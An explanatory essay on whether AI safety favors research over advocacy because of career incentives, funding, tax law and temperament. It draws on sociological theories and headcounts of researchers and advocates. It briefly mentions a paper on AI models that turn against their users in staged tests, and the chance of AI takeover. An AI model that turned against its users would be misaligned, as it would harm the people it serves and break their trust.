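# Career incentives, funding and temperament as reasons AI safety favors research over action

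## The claim and its rival explanations

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Technical researchers study how to make AI systems do what their developers intend, and how to detect when they do not. People in policy work on the laws, standards and treaties that might bind the companies building those systems. Much of the field's early money and staff came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good.

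Some people in AI safety complain that the field studies problems more readily than it acts on them. They say research is safer for a career, easier to fund, less exposed to public attack and a better match for the people the field attracts. This complaint is hard to test because it is about motives. Researchers might write many papers because they are timid, or because they looked at the options and decided that papers would help most.

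### Research, advocacy and the ground between them

Governance research is the study of how governments and companies should regulate or oversee AI, and doesn't include persuading them to do it. Advocacy means trying to persuade decision-makers or the public to support a policy or cause. Field-building means training, recruiting, funding and housing other people who work on AI safety. Critics contrast research with "action", which includes lawful advocacy and lobbying, public communication, organizing and founding organizations.

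Research and action overlap. Drafting a bill takes legal and technical study, but *AI safety advocacy* (2026), a guide from the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, lists it among advocates' jobs. A researcher who briefs a legislator may only explain a finding, or may ask for a vote. Testing a new model for a regulator is research by any ordinary standard, but a government may act on the result the same week. *Position* (2024), a paper on technical talent in government, argues that regulators urgently need technical research just to put their proposed rules into effect. Some experiments matter mostly because they persuade people. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie describes using one paper, on AI models that turn against their users in staged tests, in every presentation to policymakers.

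Definitions of advocacy also vary in breadth. BlueDot Impact's *AI safety advocacy* (2025), which draws on about 30 interviews, mostly in the UK, counts writing policy recommendations as advocacy. By that definition, a large share of governance researchers would be advocates. A narrower definition works better here because the complaint is about people who write recommendations and stop there.

Work counts as research if its purpose is to find something out, even if a regulator commissions it or a campaigner later quotes it. It counts as advocacy if its purpose is to influence a particular decision, as when someone drafts a bill for a sponsor or briefs a legislator and makes a specific request. A briefing that only explains results counts as research. Field-building is a separate category, since a training program can produce researchers or lobbyists. Founding an organization counts as action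 by the founder, even if the staff go on to do research.

### Who pays

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to pass $1 billion in 2026.

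Only a few people, called grantmakers, decide which projects receive this philanthropic money. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, estimates that a new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. A typical grant there needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigates it. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker remarked in the discussion under the post that money from other sources is scarcer. A preference shared by this small staff could therefore shape much of the field, whether or not it is sound.

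US tax law also gives donors a reason to fund research rather than lobbying. Donors can deduct gifts to a 501(c)(3) nonprofit, the ordinary charity, but the law limits how much it may lobby. A 501(c)(4) nonprofit may lobby freely, but gifts to it are not deductible. For a donor with a top tax rate of 35%, a $100 gift to a charity costs $65 after the deduction, while the same gift to a lobbying group costs the full $100. *Stop donating to AI safety research* (2026) urges donors to give up the deduction, arguing that political groups are much shorter of money than research nonprofits.

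The tax code could therefore explain part of any tilt towards research, even if nobody is prejudiced. But charities can still educate the public and do limited lobbying, so the law explains a shortage of lobbyists better than a shortage of public speakers.

### Four mechanisms

The claim's best-known proponents each blame a different part of the field. Jason Green-Lowe (2025), in *An Activist View of AI Governance*, blames funders whose staff are mostly academic researchers, and a governance workforce with about three researchers for every advocate. Green-Lowe headed the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that has since closed. Chris Clay blames training programs, nearly all of which select and produce researchers. Ryan Kidd (2025), in *AI safety undervalues founders*, blames the lower status of founders and field-builders compared with researchers.

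Several of the critics would benefit if money and esteem shifted toward them. Green-Lowe's group needed grants. Kidd, a founder of the research-training program MATS, declares a conflict of interest, and so does Segerie, who runs the think tank CeSIA and wants funders to support the kind of work it does.

Their arguments mix four mechanisms that are worth pulling apart, because each would respond to a different remedy.

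Career security is the simplest explanation. A paper stays on a CV whether or not anyone acts on it, while a campaign can fail for reasons outside the campaigner's control, and even a win is hard to credit to one group among several. As Segerie puts it, "There is no h-index for minds changed," referring to the score academics earn from citations. 80,000 Hours warns would-be advocates that the job market is still small, and that people usually move more easily from government into advocacy than back again. Newcomers can enter research through established fellowships, but advocacy has no comparable route.

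Funders' preferences affect organizations more than individuals. A grantmaker with a research background can tell a good research proposal from a bad one but may find a lobbying plan harder to judge. Segerie adds that funders treat repetition as redundant. The second team to publish a result adds little, but a minister who hears the same warning from a second, independent source may start to believe it. Research also does little harm when it fails, because usually the only loss is wasted effort.

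People whose jobs and grants are safe can still fear for their reputation. Segerie describes a joint submission to an international consultation by around ten civil-society groups, most of which had signed a public call for "red lines" on AI. The submission named no specific risk, because the drafters feared that officials who disagreed about one risk would reject all of it. CeSIA declined to sign, but it had removed the page about risks from its own website, which Segerie now regrets. BlueDot Impact notes that people who frame their work as advocacy may meet pushback, or may dislike the label themselves.

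Temperament would matter even without career incentives and funding pressures. 80,000 Hours says the field has historically attracted analytical thinkers who gravitate to research. It describes a good advocate as someone who makes small talk easily, draws energy from company and has a thick skin. Advocates must also tailor their message to audiences who may not share all their views. A higher salary may do little to persuade someone who finds such tailoring distasteful to take up advocacy.

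### Selection and incentives

A selection effect comes from who enters or stays in a group. An incentive effect comes from what the group rewards or punishes, whoever its members are. Two institutes could each have 80 people who write papers and 20 who lobby, but for different reasons. At the first, the 80 who write papers dislike politics and would do the same work at any salary. At the second, everyone would happily do either job, but the director promotes only people who write papers. An outsider could not tell the institutes apart by counting how many people do each job. If both began to promote lobbyists, more people at the second institute would soon lobby, while the first would hardly change until new people arrived.

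Temperament works mainly through selection, while career security and funders' preferences work mainly through incentives. Fear for reputation could involve either, since a field may attract cautious people or make people cautious. Kidd argues that both selection and incentives matter. In Kidd's view, the skeptical, risk-averse and theory-minded style that makes someone worry about AI seldom comes with a desire to start organizations, and pay, status and access to advisers often go to people in research roles.

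The effects reinforce each other once researchers start to hire. Suppose a field's first members are mostly academics and technical specialists, as Kidd says the founders of EA and of the neighboring rationalist movement largely were. Some of them rise to run organizations or advise donors. They choose applicants whose strengths they know how to judge, which tends to mean other researchers. The resulting jobs and grants make research the sensible choice for newcomers, even those who would have made good lobbyists, and people who cannot adapt leave. This can happen even if nobody involved dislikes advocacy. The people who can change the rewards are the ones who did well under them, and by the time anyone measures the result, the effects of taste and reward are hard to separate.

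### The rival explanation

People may instead favor research because they judge it more useful or less likely to do harm. There is a respectable case for this, and some of it comes from the critics. Segerie recalls a 2022 proposal on LessWrong, a forum where much of the field argues, to move people from technical research into buying time. The community concluded that poorly done outreach backfires, and that these people would do it poorly. Segerie, who now wants far more advocacy, thinks this was "probably reasonable on the evidence of the time."

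People worry that action could do harm in several ways. A bad paper mostly goes unread, but 80,000 Hours points out that one badly run meeting with a legislator's staff can make other groups lose access or credibility. Early rules may lock in the wrong approach, which is roughly the view Segerie attributes to Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI. The writer Richard Ngo fears that raising the alarm without concrete proposals pushes people to race and to found new AI companies. The field may even have kept the public out deliberately, since Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) describes its traditional work as having "excluded the public by design."

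Segerie answers that AI policy is already partisan and the existing rules already flawed, so there is less left to spoil. Segerie and Ball disagree more deeply about the size of the danger. If the chance that AI systems take over is near one in two, doing nothing is far worse than passing a clumsy law, but if the chance is small, Ball's caution looks sensible. People who disagree this much about the danger can reach opposite views of advocacy without any of them being timid.

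Judgment and bias can also lead a grantmaker to the same refusal. A grantmaker might turn down a lobbying plan because its failure would set back a good bill, or because the failure would hurt the grantmaker's reputation, and the applicant would get the same letter either way. Individual career choices can be just as hard to interpret, since a gifted mathematician who hates meetings may do more good in research even if the field as a whole needs more lobbyists.

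80,000 Hours cites a survey in which AI safety leaders named advocacy as the subfield with the greatest shortage of resources relative to its importance. This counts against the rival explanation in its simplest form, that the field favors research because its leaders judge research to be the better use of resources. If the leaders believe what they told the survey and the resources still go elsewhere, something besides their judgment is affecting the allocation, though it could just be a lag between changing their minds and changing their budgets.

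### What each explanation predicts

The explanations come apart when conditions change. The table sets out what each would lead one to expect if it were the main cause.

| Main cause | More money for advocacy | Higher status for advocacy | A political opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career security | Researchers move if the jobs look lasting | Researchers move, since the work now helps a career | Little movement, because openings close |
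| Funders' preferences | Would-be advocates already in the field quickly start groups | Little movement unless grantmakers share the new esteem | Little movement until grants follow |
| Fear for reputation | Little movement | Researchers and their organizations speak up without extra money | Movement if the opening makes the subject respectable |
| Temperament | Newcomers from politics take the jobs; researchers stay put | Much the same | Much the same |
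| Judgment that research is more useful | Little movement | Little movement | Researchers move, even at some cost to themselves |

An opening in a legislature tends to bring press attention and donors with it, so the identity of the people who shift from research to action is better evidence of the cause than the timing. A slow response to new money is also ambiguous. In *The Flood* (2026), Anton Leicht expects newly rich employees of AI companies to look for political causes within a year and to find only a handful of AI safety advocacy organizations in Washington. If their money then sits idle, there may be too few groups able to spend it well, even if plenty of people are willing to do the work.

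Another way to tell the explanations apart is to compare people's beliefs with their preference for research. If the preference comes from judgment, it should depend on how large they think the danger is, how soon they think it may come and whether they think any proposed bill would help. If it comes from bias, it should depend on their training and employer instead, and two people who agree about the danger should still differ in their preference if their training differed.

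An unbiased field would put the next dollar wherever it did the most good, even if that left far more people in research than in advocacy, or the reverse. Bias would show in how the field treated comparable cases. Without it, funders would hold a research agenda and a campaign to the same standard of expected benefit, and would close a fruitless research program as readily as a fruitless campaign. Organizations short of political skill would hire outsiders who had it. The balance would also shift over time, towards research when basic questions were open and towards advocacy when good proposals were going unused and legislators were ready to listen.

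Even strong evidence of bias would not reduce the value of the research itself. A scientist who went into research out of shyness can still discover something true and useful. Segerie, who would like to see at least as many advocates as researchers in US AI governance, still wants research on open questions such as whether digital minds can be sentient, and would fund a study that proved the case for advocacy wrong. But bias would weaken the argument from authority that research was the better option because many thoughtful people looked at the dangers of AI and chose it. Their choice is some evidence for this only if they would have chosen differently had the case for advocacy been stronger.

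## What the sociology of expert communities predicts

Doctors, lawyers and civil rights groups faced a similar choice between study and action long before AI safety researchers did. Four theories about such groups bear on the claim. Andrew Abbott explains why professionals look up to colleagues who avoid messy work. Benjamin Schneider explains why organizations end up with similar people. J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert studied how foundation money affected a protest movement. Peter Haas gives a reason to doubt that a community of researchers must be politically weak, because governments sometimes act on expert advice.

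### Purity and prestige

Abbott set out the theory in "Status and Status Strain in the Professions" (1981). He calls work pure when professionals can exclude from it whatever their knowledge does not cover. A profession's claim to its work rests on abstract knowledge, such as anatomy or contract law, but problems seldom fall neatly within that knowledge. A patient comes to a family doctor with a bad back, an unhappy marriage and a wish for a sick note, and the doctor has to work out which part is medical. The specialist who sees the patient next gets a purer problem, which may still be very hard but which medical knowledge covers.

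Professionals judge one another by how well they use the knowledge they share, so they give most esteem to colleagues whose work is purest. The public, by contrast, admires the doctor who acts directly on illness and distress. Abbott called the conflict between these two standards "status strain". Since promotions and honors come mostly from colleagues, ambitious professionals drift towards purer work, and a whole profession can withdraw from the problems that earned it public trust.

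In AI safety, a ranking by purity would put a proof about how a learning system behaves above a study of regulation, and both above persuading a legislator who is also thinking about jobs, donors and the next election.

Much of the evidence comes from lawyers in Chicago. John Heinz and Edward Laumann surveyed them in the 1970s and compared the prestige of legal specialties. According to AcaWiki's *Honor among lawyers*, a summary of their chapter, civil liberties law ranked low. Low-prestige specialties generally involved more public service, paid less and had lower-status clients. This fits Abbott's theory, but it also fits a simpler one, since lawyers might admire corporate law either because it is abstract or because corporations are rich.

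Rebecca Sandefur (2001), in *Work and Honor in the Law*, tested both explanations on a later sample of Chicago lawyers and found some truth in each. The lawyers esteemed work free of non-legal considerations, but they also admired service to large, wealthy organizations and looked down on serving individuals, especially those with little wealth or power. If AI safety resembles the Chicago bar, an advocate who briefs ministers should get more respect than one who organizes the public, even though both jobs are impure in Abbott's sense.

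Other sociologists doubt that impure work always lowers status. Sida Liu's *Professional Impurities* (2020) describes five ways professional work mixes with other things, including politics, and argues that some of these mixtures raise a professional's standing. *Producing Professional Authority through Scut Work* is about biosafety officers and health physicists, whose job is to get laboratory scientists to follow safety rules. Those who kept the menial parts of the job instead of passing them on gained authority over the scientists. A governance researcher who helps a legislator's staff with tedious drafting might gain influence in the same way, whatever colleagues think of it.

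Abbott's later work also suggests that purity can help a profession. According to *The professions as an object of study* (2008), Abbott's 1988 book *The System of Professions* treats abstract knowledge as the means professions use to defend their territory and take over new problems. If AI safety researchers want governments to consult them about AI ahead of economists or lawyers, they need to know things that economists and lawyers do not.

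AI safety may not be enough of a profession for any of this to apply neatly. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a 2026 conference paper in sociology, calls it a "space between fields", where researchers with mixed credentials connect universities with for-profit companies. A professor, an engineer at an AI company and a think-tank analyst may all care about their status, but among different people.

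### How organizations fill up with similar people

Schneider, an organizational psychologist, argued in "The People Make the Place" (1987) that an organization's character comes mainly from its people rather than its structure or technology. The founders set goals that reflect their own personalities. People then apply to places where they expect to feel at home, and managers choose the applicants who seem to fit. Those who turn out not to fit leave. Schneider called these steps attraction, selection and attrition, and thought that each cycle would narrow the range of people who remained. The result could be a pleasant place to work, but it could also endanger the organization's future, because people with the same outlook may fail to notice that the world has changed, or may lack the skills to respond.

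The hiring loop that Ryan Kidd describes in AI safety, where researchers rise and then hire more researchers, is close to Schneider's cycle. The model also predicts that people who quit AI safety organizations will, on average, be more drawn to politics and organizing than those who stay. Groups founded by campaigners should keep attracting campaigners. The model does not inherently favor research, so what it predicts for AI safety depends on what the founders were like.

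The best-known test supporting the model came from Schneider and colleagues in 1998. They used results from the Myers-Briggs personality questionnaire, which many psychologists consider crude, for about 13,000 managers in 142 US organizations. Managers in the same organization had more similar personalities than chance would explain. But the data covered only one point in time, so the similarity could have come from hiring or from years of working together.

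There is some direct evidence that organizations become more uniform over time, but the evidence that founders have a lasting influence through hiring is mostly indirect. Tests of the attraction step have been discouraging. In the 1989 study *Do People Make the Place?*, Robert Bretz, Ronald Ash and George Dreher found only weak support for the ideas that people prefer organizations that suit them and that those drawn to one kind of organization are unusually alike. In *ASA Theory*, Jon Billsberry used the values of 621 applicants to test whether organizations attract people who share their values, and the results did not support this.

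People may choose a line of work before they choose an employer, so applicants to rival firms may already be much alike. If so, Schneider's cycle might apply better to a field than to a single organization. Many people join AI safety as a cause before they look for a job in it. Much of the field also developed on web forums. AURA Lab's *Attraction Selection Attrition Framework*, a university guide to the model, extends the cycle to online communities, where people who feel unwelcome stop logging on. This extension is plausible but rests on analogy.

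Some people in AI safety have complained of the narrowness that Schneider warned about. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of interviews with people in the field, participants named several mistakes the movement had made, including overly theoretical arguments, insularity and a history of ignoring policy. They did not agree on a list, though. Another common complaint was that people had advocated an unhelpful pause in AI development, which is not a complaint about too little action.

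### Foundation money and protest

Funders can change what a movement does without changing anyone's mind, because they decide which groups can pay their staff. Jenkins and Eckert's "Channeling Black Insurgency" (1986) examined this in the US civil rights movement. Sociologists at the time disagreed about how wealthy patrons affect protest. Some thought outside money and professional organizers could start a movement, while others thought elites funded movements to calm them down.

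*Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of lecture slides by the sociologist Pamela Oliver, describes how Jenkins and Eckert tested these ideas. They combined newspaper data on movement events with funding data to find out whether professional organizations and outside money had started the movement, and whether elite funding had then co-opted or channeled it. Black communities had mobilized before the outside money came, which counts against the first idea. The funding peaked only after the great wave of protest had passed.

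Jenkins and Eckert concluded that foundations had channeled the movement. Protest got the foundations' attention, and they then gave mostly to moderate groups and to professional ones, with paid staff and few active members. Such groups were good at lawsuits and at making sure new laws took effect. The foundations' choices had a selection effect. As the groups they funded grew and protest faded, the movement as a whole became more professional, even if no single organization had changed its tactics. On this view, the money did not cause the decline in protest, which had already begun for other reasons.

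The slides also chart the income of seven civil rights organizations up to 1970. The National Urban League, one of the most moderate, came to receive more than $10 million a year, while none of the other six passed $3.5 million. Oliver interprets this as evidence that militancy by radicals increased funding for moderates, which matches the sociologist Herbert Haines's work on the same period. Donors who might otherwise have given nothing could see that they would have to deal with the radicals if the moderates failed.

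Some critics think "channeling" is too kind a word. The political scientist Megan Ming Francis has argued that in the 1920s the Garland Fund, a left-wing foundation, used its grants to steer the NAACP from fighting racial violence towards education. The Forge, a magazine for organizers, likewise blames funders who micromanaged Black leaders while racial violence went unaddressed. But it adds that the leaders eventually learned how to take the money and still pursue their own priorities, and when to walk away.

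These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different periods. In the 1920s, the NAACP had few other sources of large grants. By the 1960s, the civil rights movement had churches, students and local groups that would act without a foundation's approval. A funder probably has the most power over a group that cannot survive without it.

AI safety resembles the earlier case more than the later one. A small number of large donors funded it before there was any mass protest about AI to moderate. Donors in such a field may have more influence by determining which organizations ever exist than by moderating existing campaigns.

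CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil-society groups, interviewed Disha Verma of the Tech Global Institute for a 2026 report. Verma said funding in India is plentiful for people who work closely with an AI provider, help to build an AI safety institute or work with the government on regulation. But she said people who ask whether the police or welfare offices need AI at all get cut off: "There is no money for that research." This is one person's account of one country. According to the report, critical work suffers particularly when the money comes from the tech industry.

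Verma's complaint differs from that of critics inside AI safety. The funders Verma describes will pay for work on regulation, which is close to advocacy, but refuse to pay for some research. They also prefer cooperation to criticism. In the CIVICUS survey, only 17% of respondents said that their organizations try to influence how companies and governments develop, deploy or regulate AI, and about a third said they would like to. Respondents mentioned a lack of money as an obstacle, but also a shortage of technical staff, closed-door policymaking and fear of retaliation.

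### Expertise as a route to power

The political scientist Haas introduced a 1992 collection of studies on "epistemic communities", which are networks of professionals whom others recognize as experts on a subject that matters to policy. Members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, and standards for judging evidence. They also share the political aim of getting governments to use what they know.

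In Haas's account, officials turn to experts when they face a problem they do not understand, such as damage to the ozone layer. They cannot tell what is in their country's interest until someone explains what is happening. If the experts agree, their explanation shapes which options the officials consider. Some of the experts then take government jobs or seats on advisory bodies, where they can turn their ideas into routine policy. In the same collection, Haas traced this process in the protection of the ozone layer, and Emanuel Adler traced it in nuclear arms control, where American strategists developed ideas that later shaped the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses.

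Most of these are cases where experts did have influence. They show that the route can work, but they are a poor guide to how often it does, because committees that ministers ignored rarely become well-known case studies.

Haydn Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) describes something similar in AI. A 2015 conference in Puerto Rico brought researchers together to discuss safe and beneficial AI, and several thousand researchers signed the principles from a 2017 conference at Asilomar. Members of the community contributed to more than 30 national and international AI strategies. Their work also led to ethics guidelines in the EU, and the commissioner Margrethe Vestager strongly indicated that later regulation would build on it. The community Belfield describes is much broader than AI safety and includes critics of AI's present-day effects.

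Belfield reasonably calls all this activism, since the researchers wrote open letters and pressed governments as well as publishing papers. Haas's experts also wanted particular policies, and some took office to get them. The theory therefore gives only limited support for preferring research. It suggests that doing research first may be sensible, because it can earn experts a hearing, but the hearing is of little use unless they then ask for something.

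### A study of AI safety itself

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues applied some of these ideas to AI safety in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They argue that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and threats to human survival have merged into one "AI safety epistemic community". Their definition of an epistemic community is looser than Haas's because it requires shared values and methods of producing knowledge but not recognized expertise.

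The research began in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was putting large sums into AI safety. Ahmed says in a podcast interview, Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, that the team first looked at grants from Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund to see who worked in the field. They then analyzed the community's web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions to learn how it develops and sustains itself.

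The study's main finding is that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. A student might read a book about the dangers of superintelligent machines, meet others who have read it, take career advice from the same network and end up working at an AI company, while reading and discussing new research on the community's forums. Ahmed told Overthink that forum research appears without peer review and that members build on it very quickly. Members came mostly from computer science, engineering, statistics and mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics, and many had read the same few books. This is roughly what Schneider's model predicts, though the study did not measure personality or follow people who left.

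Ahmed also saw money bringing in people with no prior attachment to the cause. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, an interview with Justin Hendrix (2024), Ahmed described computer science professors who took Future Fund money to get out of a semester's teaching and thought of it as just another grant. On Overthink, Ahmed remarked that the people who want to stop AI development until proper safeguards exist are "not particularly well funded". That fits the research on patronage, though it is an interview remark without figures.

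The study casts doubt on the claim that AI safety avoids action. Ahmed and colleagues describe a community with members throughout the tech industry, universities and policy organizations, who regularly bring its ideas into public debate. Ahmed told Hendrix that the community's influence on media and policy had been "extraordinarily effective". Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the journal issue in which the study appeared, said in the same conversation that nonprofits linked to effective altruism spend $10 million a year on congressional fellowships. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, credits the study with showing that a small group relying heavily on trust and reputation has outsized influence on policy.

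Insiders such as Jason Green-Lowe see a field that hardly lobbies, while outside critics see one that dominates the conversation. Both could be right, because a community can change how officials talk about AI without getting a bill passed, and a fellow in a senator's office may have influence that a count of advocacy jobs wouldn't measure. The disagreement also depends on who counts as a member, since the community will look more influential if it includes every worried engineer and congressional aide. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Safety Community Exists but Its Impact Is Uncertain* (2024) saw the community's political influence in a US Senate plan for AI policy, but acknowledged that nobody can define the community precisely.

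The study has other limits. It began with one donor's grants, which would make funded organizations easier to see than unfunded ones. It deliberately left out neighboring groups, such as researchers who study AI's present-day harms, so it cannot show whether AI safety is more closed or more research-minded than they are. It also treats research and policy advocacy as one effort and does not examine why members choose one over the other.

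The paper's peer review was also unusual. It appeared in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a 2024 special issue of the online journal First Monday, and the editors told Hendrix that the contributors had reviewed one another's work. Many of the papers had struggled elsewhere because earlier reviewers found them too negative about a community or too quick to generalize. The editors think those reviewers were reluctant to discuss power, but some of the objections may also have been valid.

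Most of the people Ahmed interviewed struck her as very earnest. That makes crude careerism a less likely explanation, but it doesn't refute the theories, since an earnest person can still admire pure work or take the job that has funding.

### Where the theories disagree

An AI safety researcher who has published ten admired papers and never spoken to a legislator could fit either theory. Abbott's theory suggests that the researcher has followed the rewards and that further success will lead to still purer work. Haas's theory suggests that the researcher has been building the standing that makes officials listen. The evidence therefore has to come from what respected researchers do next. Taking government posts and arguing for particular policies would favor Haas's theory, while leaving such work to junior colleagues would favor Abbott's.

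Schneider and Haas would also disagree about whether similarity among AI safety people is a weakness. Schneider thinks uniformity leaves a group badly prepared for new conditions, such as a legislature that suddenly wants to act. In Haas's account, experts gain much of their influence by agreeing with one another, which is easier when they have similar training. But similar training has not produced agreement on policy in AI safety. Ahmed told Overthink that the community is very divided about regulation, and officials who hear several answers from experts can choose the one they like.

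The theories also predict different results from new money for campaigns. Schneider's model, like the explanation from temperament, implies that outsiders would take most of the new jobs. Jenkins and Eckert's findings suggest that the money would go mainly to moderate, professional groups, so it might pay for more lobbyists without building much of a popular movement. If Haines's finding about the civil rights movement also applies to AI, loud protest against AI companies would raise donations to the field's more respectable institutions, many of which do research. Grant records would then show money moving towards research, even though protest had helped to bring it in.

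## Headcounts of researchers and advocates, and what ratio would be right

In 2025 Jason Green-Lowe counted 202.5 full-time equivalent (FTE) researchers and 55.75 FTE advocates working on AI governance in the United States, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. One FTE is one person's full-time work, or the same amount shared among several people. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie repeats the ratio, the firmest estimate in this debate, in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*.

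### How Green-Lowe counted

Green-Lowe sorted staff at relevant organizations mostly by job title, using the organizations' public websites with some help from LinkedIn. Green-Lowe counted fellows and policy analysts as researchers, and government relations associates, communications directors and engagement specialists as advocates. Managers' time was split according to what their staff did, and fundraisers and operations staff were divided in proportion to each organization's mix of research and advocacy. Deciding whether someone worked on AI governance at all was often a "snap judgment", and some people counted as half-time.

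The count leaves out technical researchers because Green-Lowe's complaint is about governance. It also leaves out government employees, who aren't supposed to push particular policies, and people who recruit, raise funds or organize conferences for the field. Professors count only if they belong to a research institute, policy institute or advocacy group. Green-Lowe omitted the 22 staff of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, doubting that governance was their main purpose. The count also omits the ten staff of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which Green-Lowe ran, because CAIP was short of money and its staff would probably soon need jobs in other fields.

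Not everyone left in the count belongs to AI safety. Green-Lowe deliberately included people with a broad range of opinions, as long as they seemed to favor some kind of active governance of AI. The ratio among people worried about catastrophe could be higher or lower.

Green-Lowe never published the list of names. Some organizations that worry about catastrophic risks try hard to look like mainstream think tanks, and others want to avoid attacks from politicians such as Senator Ted Cruz. Green-Lowe thinks they are wrong to be so discreet, but expected a public list to distract from the argument and offered to show it privately to people with a good reason to ask. Anyone could repeat the work, which Green-Lowe says took only a few hours, but outsiders can't check how Green-Lowe classified particular people. The organizations' discretion is weak evidence that they fear for their reputations,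 since a group that expected no penalty for its views would have less reason to hide them.

### What moves the ratio

Green-Lowe is confident that the true ratio, by this method, is between 3 and 4. These recalculations from Green-Lowe's figures show that other reasonable choices would put it outside that range.

| Choice | Researchers per advocate |
|---|---|
| As published | 3.6 |
| Add CAIP's ten staff as advocates | 3.1 |
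| Add Epoch AI's 22 staff as researchers | 4.0 |
| Add 64 researchers at three UK organizations | 4.8 |
| Researchers spend 10% of their time on advocacy, at half the effectiveness of a full-time advocate | 2.8 |
| Researchers spend 25% of their time on advocacy, at full effectiveness | 1.4 |

The UK organizations are GovAI, Apollo Research and the Center on Long-Term Risk. Green-Lowe left them out because they are based abroad, but thinks much of their work applies to the United States, and knew of no British group of similar size that lobbies the US government. Apollo mostly tests AI models, so counting all its staff as governance researchers would overstate the number of researchers.

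Job titles probably distort the ratio of researchers to advocates more than any missing organization does. A policy analyst who spends the week drafting a bill for a senator is doing advocacy but counts as a researcher, which raises the ratio. Counting a communications director who only publicizes papers as an advocate lowers it. The first error may well be larger, because charities that must limit their lobbying have a reason to choose scholarly titles.

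Green-Lowe tried to correct for researchers who also advocate, assuming that each spends a tenth of the working week on advocacy and achieves half as much per hour as a professional. This adds about 10 advocates to the count and removes about 20 researchers. Green-Lowe considers these assumptions generous, because people who rarely meet politicians get little practice and may have to fly in and take whatever meetings they can get. A full-time lobbyist can afford an office near the Capitol and expensive directories of congressional staff. Green-Lowe also suspects that researchers overrate their own influence, and suggests they ask themselves which officials they spoke to this month and what those officials will now do differently.

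These guesses are plausible, but nobody has checked them against records of how researchers spend their time. For research and advocacy to be equal, researchers would have to spend about 36% of their time on advocacy and be as good at it as professional advocates. That seems unlikely across the whole field, so the field probably still leans towards research after any reasonable correction.

### A wider count

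In 2025, Stephen McAleese estimated that AI safety had about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) worldwide in technical work and 500 in non-technical work, compared with 300 and 100 in 2022. McAleese used Google and an AI research tool to find organizations, then estimated their staff from their websites. On these figures, non-technical work grew much faster, partly because governments set up new bodies such as the European AI Office, which accounts for 50 of the FTEs.

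McAleese labels each non-technical organization by type, and the totals are 161 FTEs in research, 20 in forecasting and 79 in advocacy. But another 223 are labeled "governance", a category that includes government offices, OpenAI's policy staff and Encode AI, which Green-Lowe lists as an advocacy group. Counting all 223 as researchers would give about five researchers or forecasters for every advocate, while counting them all as advocates would put advocates in the majority. McAleese's figures therefore don't show whether Green-Lowe's ratio holds outside the United States.

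Readers said some of McAleese's counts were too low and others too high. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI said the center had about 18 people working on technical safety, where McAleese had listed 10, and that many Chinese groups were missing. Someone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge thought perhaps a quarter of the 25 full-time equivalents listed for that centre worked on the risks of advanced AI.

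No later count of either kind seems to exist. In July 2026 Segerie still took the US ratio from Green-Lowe and the size of the field from McAleese. Both figures are probably out of date, since Coefficient Giving has greatly increased its funding.

### Why Green-Lowe thinks the ratio is backwards

Green-Lowe argues that a different ratio of researchers to advocates would work better, because research helps mainly by making advocates more effective. Suppose a builder has a year to fill 300 acres with houses. With a crew of 1,000, it makes sense to have one full-time surveyor, because the other 999 all work better on a well-planned site. But a full-time surveyor on a crew of two would be absurd, because only one person would be left to build. Green-Lowe thinks US AI governance resembles the two-person crew.

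Work can also be several levels removed from its goal. For someone training for a marathon, running is zero levels removed. Buying running shoes is one level removed, reading shoe reviews is two, installing a faster browser to read the reviews is three, and learning HTML to choose a better browser is four.

Green-Lowe thinks the goal of AI governance is to change the incentives of the companies that develop AI. Level 0 is the work of people who can do that directly, such as legislators, regulators and judges. Advocates work at level 1. Green-Lowe's example is a letter that asked a specific official, California's attorney general, to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company. Level 2 is drafting laws or running polls for advocates to use, and Green-Lowe would assign perhaps 10% or 20% of the field to it. Level 3 is commenting on a proposal, or suggesting a new one that somebody else must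 draft.

Most of the research Green-Lowe describes is at level 4. One example, a 55-page overview of catastrophic risks from AI, has about six pages of suggestions for addressing them. Another, a 73-page study of extinction risk by the research organization RAND, mainly recommends further research. Green-Lowe calls such papers excellent scholarship, but says they can affect a company only if someone turns them into a proposal, someone else drafts it, an advocate takes it to a politician and the politician acts. With fewer than 60 advocates, one of these steps will probably fail.

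The surveyor example doesn't show that the core team must always be larger. If surveyors make builders more productive, builders also make surveyors more useful, since a plan for houses that nobody builds is worthless. Support staff should be few only if the benefit of adding more of them shrinks quickly, as it does with surveyors. In surgery it shrinks more slowly, and one surgeon may need several other people in the room.

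The levels are also less fixed than they appear in the marathon analogy. Technical research can reach policymakers without the intermediate steps, as the paper in Segerie's presentations to them does. Green-Lowe's count of the people whom research supports also leaves out civil servants, journalists and AI companies' own staff, who use governance research too.

A sympathetic reader liked the marathon comparison but doubted the numbering. Green-Lowe replied that the exact levels didn't matter and that research can have enormous leverage when it is new and many people can use it. The first study of which curable diseases are neglected could help a million doctors and nurses, while the 200th study of AI risk could help about 60 advocates.

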